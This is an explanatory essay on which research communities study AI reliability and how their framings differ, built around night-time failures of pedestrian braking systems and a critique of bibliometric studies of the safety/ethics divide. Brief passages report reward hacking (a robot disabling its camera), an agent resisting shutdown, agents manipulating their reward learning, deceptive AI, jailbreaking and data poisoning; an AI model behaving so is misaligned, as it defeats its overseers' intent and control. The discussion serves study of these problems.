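# Who does AI reliability research, and how their framing shapes its goals

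## What is AI reliability research, and which communities do it?

AI reliability research is the study of how to build AI systems that work dependably, measure whether they do, and limit the damage when they fail. These systems range from the software that triggers a car's emergency brake to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing a database with little human supervision. Several groups do this research: machine-learning researchers, security researchers, safety engineers, scholars of fairness and accountability, people who apply AI to public problems, and people who worry that much more capable AI could cause a catastrophe. Their methods overlap considerably. They differ partly in their framing, which is how they define a problem, who they think it harms, and what they would count as solving it. They also differ partly in which departments, laboratories, funders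 and venues fund, review and reward their work.

### Basic terms

Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under the conditions of its use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, uses the definition from an international standard: a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Whether a system counts as reliable therefore depends on which conditions are specified. If a carmaker specifies its braking system for lit streets only, the system can meet the definition and still fail to brake for any pedestrian on a dark country road.

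Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change, and NIST extends the idea to uses that nobody anticipated. Adversarial robustness is the special case in which someone alters the inputs on purpose to cause errors. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, if a model trained mostly on daytime pictures is used at night, the change in light is the shift, and the model is robust to it if its error rate doesn't rise.

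Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that a system should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a detector reports 90% confidence in each of 100 night-time detections but is correct on 60 of them, a calibration gap of 0.3. For a driver, this overconfidence may be worse than an accurate low score, which could prompt the car to slow down or hand over control.

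Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability (which includes calibration) and safety (which here means only that failures stay within a tolerable severity). Their robustness scores divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1, so a detector that found 90 of 100 pedestrians by day and 45 of 100 by night would score 0.5. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². A system that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 1. A system that always fails also scores 1, so consistency has to be considered alongside a measure of success. When they tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

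Communities group reliability, robustness and safety differently, so two researchers who both report progress on "reliability" may have measured different things. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness and safety as parts of reliability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats reliability as one attribute of dependability, alongside availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. NIST counts robustness as a contributor to validity and lists safety as a separate characteristic.

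### One failure, six descriptions

Many new cars have automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared the crash records of vehicles with and without it. The equipped vehicles had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes across all light conditions combined, but the researchers found no difference at night on roads without streetlights. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American Automobile Association (AAA) reported that the systems it tested at night avoided 60% of impacts, up from 0% in similar tests in 2019, though results varied between car models. The improvement shows that the failure can be partly fixed, but because AAA staged its tests with a pedestrian target,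 the 60% figure is little guide to how many real crashes the newer systems prevent.

A machine-learning researcher would call this a generalisation gap: the model does well on data that resemble its training data and worse on data that do not. The researcher would not single out a victim, and would count a lower error rate on new night images as success. The remedies are more night images, real or artificial, or training methods that make the model rely less on brightness. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists testing tools of this type, including DeepTest, which transforms images to imitate camera noise, and DeepRoad, which generates new driving scenes. The same gap can also appear unexpectedly. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), IIHS found that clothing which makes people stand out to human drivers may hide them from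 braking systems, and AAA saw night-time responses to such clothing range from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. A likely reason is that people in reflective strips look unlike the pedestrians in the training images.

Security researchers start with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and then ask whether the system holds up against that attacker. They treat poor night vision as a weakness someone could exploit, for example by choosing clothing, lighting or painted patterns that make a detector fail. They care less about the average error rate at night than about the worst error an attacker can deliberately cause. Li and colleagues mention DeepBillboard, a tool for designing roadside billboards that could make a self-driving car steer wrongly.

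To a safety engineer, the missed pedestrian suggests a missing safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A product's makers should present one before the product goes on the road. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. It draws on a draft automotive standard called SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". The older standard for road vehicles deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, while SOTIF deals with systems that work exactly as designed but are dangerous because they perceive too little, such as a camera in the dark. Under SOTIF, engineers list the hazards and look for the conditions that trigger them. If the remaining risk is unreasonable, they change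 the function and repeat the process. They also search for hazardous situations that nobody has listed yet.

This requires a lot of evidence. Borg and colleagues followed a six-stage procedure from the University of York that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, covering requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. They found that even a minimal set of driving conditions led to a large safety case. They also cite earlier work on automotive perception, which concluded that accuracy metrics cannot show whether a system is safe. A machine-learning researcher who halves the night-time error rate has therefore given the safety engineer one piece of evidence, but the engineer still has to write the safety argument. SOTIF expressly excludes deliberate attacks, so the SMIRK safety case does not discuss security.

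Fairness researchers ask which people a system fails to detect. Li and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images, which they labelled by hand for gender and age. On average, the proportion of children that the detectors missed was 20.14% higher than the proportion of adults. Across all the images, the gap was 1.19% between men and women and 0.44% between people with darker and lighter skin. At night, however, the detectors missed women more often than men. A single error rate for "pedestrians at night" would hide these differences. The skin-tone result should be treated with caution because only one of the four datasets had enough variety to test it. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a result in the other direction, with its detector doing better on darker skin by every measure except confidence in correct detections. Unequal harm is therefore well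 supported in this example for age and, at night, for gender, but not for skin tone.

Someone who works on AI for social good would start from pedestrian deaths. Over 75% of US pedestrian fatalities happen after dark, according to AAA figures in the AASHTO Journal, and pedestrian deaths rose by more than 80% in 15 years. On this account, the problem is public road safety, and a detector that fails at night fails when people need it most. Better street lighting or lower speed limits would also count as solutions, which they would not on any of the accounts above.

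The remaining description comes from people concerned with long-term risk, the risk that much more capable AI causes catastrophic or irreversible harm, including human extinction. They see the missed pedestrian as a small instance of a general problem, in which a trained system meets conditions unlike its training and makes a bad decision without any sign that it can't handle them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) expected such problems to matter more as AI grows more capable and takes on more important functions. But AAA's figures suggest that better technology has been making this particular failure less common, so the argument about long-term risk has to rest on the stakes. A system that rarely errs can still do more harm than one that errs often if it controls much more. It remains an open question whether errors of perception in a car teach us anything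 about errors of judgement in a far more capable agent, and the pedestrian data cannot settle it.

### Where the communities come from

Dependability engineering is the oldest of these traditions. In the 1960s computer engineers worked out how redundant parts could mask the failure of any one of them. In 1967 Algirdas Avižienis combined that theory with practical methods of error detection, diagnosis and recovery in the concept of fault-tolerant systems. The professional society IEEE formed a technical committee on the subject in 1970. Jean-Claude Laprie set out a common terminology in a 1985 conference paper and a 1992 book, and the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues built on them. The community works mainly in regulation, standards and certification. The US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, illustrates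 the standard of proof.

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a written specification rather than testing it on examples, belongs to this tradition. So does reachability analysis, a related technique from control engineering that designers use to calculate which states a vehicle could get into and rule out the dangerous ones. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, trace this reliance on mathematical guarantees and physical redundancy to safety-critical fields such as aerospace. The approach is hard to apply to machine learning because, while an engineer can specify how much a brake must slow a car in two seconds, nobody has a formal specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Borg and colleagues relied on testing for their safety case, and judged it substantially more mature than formal methods for that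 kind of neural network.

Research on the robustness of neural networks expanded after two papers on what are now called adversarial examples. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a quick way to compute such changes and attributed the weakness to the networks' nearly linear behaviour. Machine-learning researchers took the finding as a sign that high test accuracy concealed something odd about what networks learn, while security researchers, who had long studied how spammers evade filters, saw it as a form of attack. The machine-learning researchers work in university departments and company laboratories and publish mainly at two large conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and the International Conference on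 Machine Learning (ICML). Security researchers can also publish at computer-security conferences, where reviewers expect a clear account of who the attacker is.

The fairness and accountability community studies how deployed systems harm people and groups, and who should be held responsible. Andrus and colleagues trace it to data mining and to older concerns about bias in computer systems. They say it was later spurred by the news organisation ProPublica's investigation into racial inequality in software for pretrial detention, and by legal arguments that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. The workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) first met in December 2014. It grew into a conference now known as FAccT, which first met in February 2018, although Andrus and colleagues date its establishment to 2017. The conference belongs to the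 Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, but lawyers and social scientists have a strong presence there. The community is increasingly willing to discuss cases, such as police facial recognition, where the right technical fix may be not to have a system.

AI for social good is the loosest grouping, made up of projects that apply AI to public problems such as health, disaster response and conservation. These projects usually partner with an agency or charity responsible for addressing the problem. NeurIPS hosted a workshop called AI for Social Good in 2018, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence runs a special track on AI for social impact at its conference. Many contributors come from one of the other communities and return to it afterwards. Reliability matters to them for practical reasons, because a flood forecast or screening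 tool has to work in the field to be useful.

The long-term safety community consists of researchers who say they work on AI to reduce long-term risk. Its ideas come from writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more capable than people while pursuing badly specified goals. Andrus and colleagues write that AI safety is organised around the danger of extinction, fair machine learning around inequity, and research on robots and vehicles that work among people around accidents. The community's early institutions were small and either at the edge of computer science or outside it. They included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which has since closed, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Philanthropy funded much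 of the work. By the mid-2010s, members of the community also worked in university groups and at companies such as OpenAI.

### Long-term risk in the language of reliability

In 2016 this community began to present its concerns in terms familiar to machine-learning researchers. That summer, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day programme. *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* describes it as addressing technical challenges of "AI robustness and reliability", with the aim of making AI beneficial in the long run. Over 50 people from 25 institutions attended, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), and the weekend workshops had titles such as transparency and robustness.

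*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June of that year and did more than any other document to establish the new vocabulary. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They left out superintelligence because they thought practical problems in current machine learning were enough for a productive discussion of accidents, and that invoking extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

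Amodei and colleagues sorted the problems by where a design goes wrong and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. The robot then knocks over a vase because that is faster (a negative side effect), or switches off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of the objective while defeating its purpose). The designer may instead know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. For example, the robot should keep a stray phone and throw out a sweet wrapper, but it can only rarely ask the people in the office what they have lost. The learning can also go wrong even when the objective is fine. The robot may try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (a failure of safe exploration), or carry habits from the office onto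 a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distribution shift, the same problem as the braking system at night).

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, match several items on the list to older arguments about superintelligence. They relate side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that harms everyone in its pursuit of paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking, and scalable oversight to the problem of supervising a machine smarter than its supervisors. They give no such precedent for safe exploration or distribution shift, the two problems for which Amodei and colleagues reported a sizable body of earlier machine-learning research. So the list combined problems that machine-learning researchers already studied with others that had mostly been discussed in the literature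 on superintelligence, and it treated them all the same way.

One simple way to discourage a robot from causing side effects is to penalise it for any difference between the present state of its surroundings and the state at the start. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot trained this way would also resist changes from every other source, including the actions of other agents. The paper thus translates a central fear in the writing about superintelligence, a machine that fights human interference, into a defect in a penalty term, and suggests a few possible repairs. It also briefly raises the question of whether an agent might stop a person from shutting it down, which it calls interesting but does not pursue. Amodei and colleagues expected the problems to grow because more systems would learn by trial and error, their environments would become more complex, and more of them would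 act directly on the world, where people cannot always correct a mistake in time.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the six authors, also organised the workshops called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". Steinhardt's first call for papers (2016) was for a meeting at ICML on 23 June 2016, which had six organisers, including two MIRI researchers. Steinhardt's second call (2016) was for a meeting at NIPS that December. NIPS printed an abstract for the December meeting and ICML printed one for a third meeting in 2017, both titled *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. The wording differs across these two calls and two abstracts.

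| Text | Topics named | Wording that suggests long-term concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, call for ICML, June 2016 | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run" |
| Steinhardt, call for NIPS, December 2016 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring | Learning human values; reliability as systems gain autonomy |
| NIPS, abstract of the same meeting | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring | Reliability as systems gain autonomy |
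| ICML, abstract for 2017 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation | None |

All four texts give self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants, or similar systems, as examples. A safety engineer could have read the 2017 abstract without guessing that anyone connected with the series was thinking about extinction. However, the second call listed CSER and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker interested in long-term risk, among its sponsors.

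CSER says on its website that it sponsors these workshops because they "embed safety in the wider field", and it counts all 29 papers at the December meeting as AI safety papers. Viktoriya Krakovna works at the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with long-term risk. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that the workshop "also covered long-term problems" and picked out three papers as relevant to them: one on agents that manipulate their own reward learning, one on robots with off switches, and one on teaching agents to avoid repeated catastrophic mistakes. She did not claim that her list was complete.

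The change of language has two possible explanations. One is that the field matured out of pure speculation, as *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential safety, describes. The argument of Amodei and colleagues about precision fits that account. The other is that the language was a way to recruit researchers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a successor agenda that put robustness and monitoring first. Dan Hendrycks then explained the choice of words in a newsletter on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He wrote that the paper was meant for ordinary machine-learning researchers, so "we kept x-risks [existential risks] implicit". He wanted over a third of the machine-learning community to work on safety, and thought that agendas about human-level AI alone would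 never achieve this. For readers already worried about existential risk, he explained how the research problems related to it. For example, detecting anomalous inputs would help to catch deceptive AI systems.

Both accounts can be true of the same people. Hendrycks also held that many of the problems were worth solving for present-day reasons, and a method for spotting unfamiliar inputs works the same way whatever its inventor's motive. The borrowing soon became explicit when *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applied hazard analysis and systems safety, the working methods of the dependability community, to existential risk.

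### Overlapping membership and the dispute over "AI safety"

The communities are traditions, and people move between them. Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI helped write two research agendas, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Their co-authors on the second included Nicholas Carlini of Google, who is best known for breaking defences against adversarial examples. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning and is an author of the agent-reliability paper by Rabanser and colleagues, which takes its categories from aviation and nuclear power. Laboratories also span communities: Google employed authors of both agendas and sells products that all six descriptions could fit. Roytburg and Miller, who sorted conference papers by keyword, classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixing safety and ethics,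 but found that the two sides rarely collaborated.

The fields' names are a poor guide to these differences. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) observe that nearly everyone wants AI systems to be safe, fair and able to run without constant supervision. They suggest treating labels such as AI "safety" and "fair" machine learning as metaphors for what each group sees as its special contribution.

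"AI safety" is the most disputed label, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report in *What Is AI Safety?* that researchers have no consensus on what it covers. They defend a broad definition, the Safety Conception, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but act on a narrower one. In practice, people tend to reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems or treat it as a branch of safety engineering, and both uses push work on bias, privacy and misinformation to the margins.

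Whether work on the pedestrian detector counts as AI safety depends on the definition. Under the Safety Conception, research to fix the detector is AI safety, and so is research on why it misses more children than adults. If the term means catastrophic risk from future systems, neither qualifies, except perhaps as practice. Amodei and colleagues would count the night-time failure as an accident, and so as a safety problem, but they treated fairness, privacy and security as separate subjects, which they supported. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the Amodei paper as an example of something like the Safety Conception, but the fit is loose because the paper's subject excludes hacked or biased detectors. Rabanser and colleagues would consider only how bad the consequences of a failure were. NIST would plainly count the braking failure as a safety problem, because its definition of safety is about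 whether a system endangers life, health, property or the environment. That definition comes from the same international standard as NIST's definition of reliability.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini insist that the definition matters for more than terminology. A field's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with, whose standards they use to judge results, and which experts governments consult on AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini support the broad definition because they think it makes people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. Its weakness is that it includes almost everyone. Engineers who tune a car company's night-vision camera become AI safety researchers, so a funder or student can't tell from the label whether a project was meant to reduce long-term risk.

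## How separate are these communities?

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom write papers together or discuss each other's positions in print. Three recent bibliometric studies, which look for patterns across large sets of publications, support this. They measure the size of the gap less reliably, because their figures depend heavily on how they sort papers and authors into fields.

Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined whether papers in one field respond to papers in the other. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro, of the Data & Society Research Institute, measured how much safety and ethics research leading conferences accept and whose harms it discusses.

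All three studies compare only two fields, "ethics" and "safety", rather than all six communities. "Ethics" corresponds fairly well to the fairness and accountability community. "Safety" mixes the long-term safety community with many machine-learning researchers who may study robustness or interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs) for other reasons. Dependability engineers, security researchers and people in AI for social good mostly have no category of their own. Roytburg and Miller set their filter to reject papers on traditional cybersecurity and papers that merely apply AI to another domain. We therefore can't use these studies to judge how separate safety engineers are from machine-learning researchers.

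### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. On 225 hand-labelled examples, this search found 90.67% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41.3% and 56%. They therefore had a language model check whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics, which cut the set from 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

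They then scored each paper by its keywords. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874 papers), one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and one with both as mixed (609). They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. The network links authors who have written a paper together. It excludes authors with only one paper, which leaves 4,564 people.

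Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of links join two authors on the same side. They use this share to measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. If authors had chosen their partners without regard to field, about half of the links would have joined authors on the same side, given how many links each side has.

Authors tend to work with people on their own side more than chance would explain. This tendency, called homophily, was significantly stronger in the real network than in either of two kinds of randomised network, or null models. One keeps every link but reassigns the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. The other keeps each author's number of co-authors but randomises who those co-authors are.

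The size of the effect is harder to interpret because 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but this cannot be correct. By their definition, no paper by a pure safety author has an ethics keyword, and every paper by a pure ethics author has one. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore could not have written a paper together, so a network of only pure authors would have a homophily of 100%.

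Roytburg and Miller almost certainly assigned each mixed author to a side, so some of the collaboration "within safety" may be between people who also publish on ethics. Their other figures match a calculation that has no separate group of links for mixed authors. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay on the same side. If there are 1,000 links between the sides, there must be about 2,774 within safety and 2,145 within ethics. The links within the two sides then make up 83.1% of the total, exactly as reported. The same calculation reproduces their results for a second network, in which the links join papers, and for the author network after they removed its best-connected members.

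Labelling authors by their papers also creates some homophily by itself. If two authors have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of each author's record is the same paper, so they will tend to get the same label whatever their preferences. Shuffling the labels removes this overlap from the comparison network but not from the real one. A fairer test would label each pair of coauthors using only the papers they did not write together.

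### Is there a schism?

Roytburg and Miller call the divide between safety and ethics a "schism" and argue that contact across it depends on a handful of people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides and found that 58.0% of these chains run through the 1% of authors with the most co-authors. But a few prolific people connect most co-authorship networks, and when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, 52.9% of the chains still run through the top 1%. The boundary between safety and ethics therefore accounts for about five percentage points. For the top 5% of authors, it accounts for less than two, because 88.1% of the chains run through them in the real network and 86.4% with shuffled labels.

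The randomly rewired network differs more, with the top 1% carrying 38.3%. But rewiring also breaks up the research teams that any field has, so this comparison is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Roytburg and Miller also report that the share carried by the top 1% falls to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected authors. The same happens in both randomised networks, because removed authors can't connect anyone.

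They also counted how many pairs of authors can reach each other through a limited number of co-authorship steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-side pairs (one ethics author and one safety author) can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller treat this shortfall as confirmation of the schism. However, two ethics authors are even less likely to reach each other than a cross-side pair is. Ethics researchers seem to be more scattered, which lowers every figure that includes them. Within seven steps, cross-side pairs and the average same-side pair differ by only one percentage point, which is no longer statistically significant.

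The two fields also share conferences. Silva found 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. On this evidence, "schism" is too strong a word, because although most researchers prefer co-authors from their own side, many publish on both sides and the two groups often attend the same meetings. The data cover only co-authorship at conferences, so they miss people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

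### Do papers respond to the other field?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers come from FAccT and its sister conference, AIES, since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they assembled the 1,780 safety papers by adding papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers to an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work. They therefore classified papers largely by where they appeared or who wrote them. The laboratories include Google Research and Meta, which also do a great deal of ordinary machine learning.

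They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. They treated scores below 3 as low, which divided the papers into four groups.

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
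| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The 95.4% figure supports the claim that the fields mostly ignore each other in print, but it doesn't show that they do so deliberately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the other side, but their scoring counts any paper that leaves out the other field as disengaged. A paper about mislabelled training images has no particular reason to discuss racial justice or human extinction. Specialised papers rarely discuss neighbouring fields, and the study doesn't compare these two fields with another pair, such as computer vision and robotics, so it doesn't show whether 95.4% is unusual.

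Most papers, 75% in ethics and 60% in safety, do not refer to the other field at all. Ethics papers are more often hostile to the other field, with 1.48% in the confrontation group compared with 0.34% of safety papers. Some ethics papers argue that fears about losing control of AI assume that the systems work, when many deployed systems do not. Others argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. They also describe a scoping argument against ethics research, in which engineers complain that calls for justice are too general to build into a model. New evidence about AI's capabilities can settle whether AI works well enough to be dangerous, but progress in AI won't resolve the other two disputes, which concern priorities and methods.

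The scores are uncertain. A language model assigned them, and the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand. Their agreement with the model was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons wherever scores differed and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Scoring errors matter most for the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, where a few changed scores would shift the percentages noticeably.

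Silva measures the distance between safety and ethics research differently, by comparing the kinds of evidence papers use and how often their abstracts mention harm. Automated metrics appear in 93.8% of safety papers and 68.5% of ethics papers. Data from human participants appear in 1.1% of safety papers and 9.8% of ethics papers, and audits in 0.4% and 4.9%. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts.

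Silva's main concern is anti-Blackness. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, she argues that the definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. She coded only titles and abstracts, so her counts miss any discussion of race in the body of a paper. Silva acknowledges that the low numbers partly reflect her coding rules, which put most research on social bias in language models under ethics. She therefore also recorded the vocabulary of the 254 papers that focus on race, whichever field they were in, and found that only three describe the racial harm in safety terms. Several of the others study harm caused by safety measures, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English. Researchers who improve such a filter and those who document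 its effects on Black users are studying the same system, but they usually describe the problem in different terms.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year and found that safety and ethics papers have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform.

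### Why robustness has not brought the fields together

Both fields study robustness. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, safety researchers examine how much a model's performance drops under a distribution shift, and ethics researchers examine whether a model that was fair on its training data stays fair. Papers on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data now also appear at ethics conferences. Robustness therefore seems like a topic that could bring the two fields together.

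Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh categorized papers by the solutions the papers discuss. They put 20.19% of disengaged papers in the category "robustness and adversarial resilience", but none of the 59 bridging papers and none of the 32 confrontational ones. At the rate for disengaged papers, the category would have included about 12 bridging papers and six confrontational ones, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

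The coding rules are part of the explanation. Under the language model's instructions, a paper combining a fairness metric with a robustness technique counts as integration only if it treats them as the concerns of two fields and connects them. Showing that a lack of robustness leads to discrimination is not enough by itself. For example, a paper showing that pedestrian detectors fail at night and that this failure affects women most would probably score low on integration, even though it combines robustness and fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention a real paper that unites robustness, fairness and causality in a single metric. They class it as coexistence because it discusses the concerns of ethics only in its motivation.

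A bridging paper on robustness could also have ended up under another heading because of how they defined the categories. "Robustness and adversarial resilience" comes from their list for safety papers and is broad enough to include methods for learning from fewer examples. Their ethics list has its own category for robustness and reliability, but it puts the 78 papers on fairness under distribution shift in the fairness category. One researcher assigned all the categories from titles and abstracts, and nobody checked them independently.

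Even so, the coding rules probably do not explain everything, because robustness contrasts so strongly with another topic. Papers on human values and moral reasoning make up 30.51% of the bridging group and 31.25% of the confrontational group, but only 9.87% of the disengaged group. Work on reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people want, shows a similar pattern. Researchers on these topics have to decide whose values a system should follow, which leads directly to the dispute between the fields. Robustness researchers can usually avoid that question. They can test a detector on darker images, report the error rate and publish without taking a view on whether discrimination or extinction is the more serious problem. A fairness researcher can then use the same method for a different purpose without needing to argue with its inventor.

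Researchers can share robustness methods because doing so requires so little agreement. The zeros are good evidence that researchers do not debate the divide in papers about robustness, but weak evidence that technical knowledge fails to cross it. A better test would be to trace which robustness methods each field cites from the other. Roytburg and Miller rejected citations as a noisy signal of collaboration, but for this question citations would be more informative than co-authorship.

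Researchers in the two fields also have technical reasons to talk, because progress on one field's goal can come at the expense of the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that achieving both robustness and privacy in learning is harder than achieving either alone. They also cite Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of these conflicts and whom they harm.

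### How the definition of safety changes the counts

Silva started with 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. A second stage kept safety and ethics papers only if that concern was at least as important as the paper's other goals. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

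By this count, safety grew from 34 accepted papers (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, so safety overtook it in 2025, when ethics had 1,213 papers. Agreement between the first language model and a second one had a kappa of 0.89 on which papers to keep at the initial stage, but only 0.46 on the later test of importance. The growth is far too large to be explained by classification errors, but they make safety's narrow lead over ethics in 2025 less certain.

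The definition of safety matters more than the errors. Silva chose a narrow one, centred on highly capable systems, because it matches the frameworks AI companies use to decide when a risk requires action. Under her rules, research on adversarial robustness counts as reliability if it concerns a narrow vision model, and as safety if it concerns a language model or an agent. The studies would therefore classify the same kinds of work differently, as these invented examples show.

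| Invented paper | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a pedestrian detector against painted patterns (ICML) | Safety, if it uses a listed keyword | Safety if from a listed source, otherwise absent | Reliability |
| Defending a language-model agent against hidden instructions (ICML) | Safety, if it uses a listed keyword | Safety if from a listed source, otherwise absent | Safety |
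| Reducing a pedestrian detector's errors at night (FAccT) | Safety, if it uses a listed keyword | Ethics | Reliability |
| Explaining why detectors miss more children (FAccT) | Ethics, if it uses a listed keyword | Ethics | Ethics |

Silva compared her classification with Roytburg and Miller's on the 4,317 papers in both studies. The two largely agree about ethics but disagree about safety. Silva put 81.1% of their ethics papers in her own ethics class. Of their 1,882 safety papers, she put 27.3% in safety, 31.0% in reliability, 32.1% in general machine learning and 9.6% in ethics. Some of those in general machine learning use safety terms in another sense, for example in work on cautious methods of learning by trial and error.

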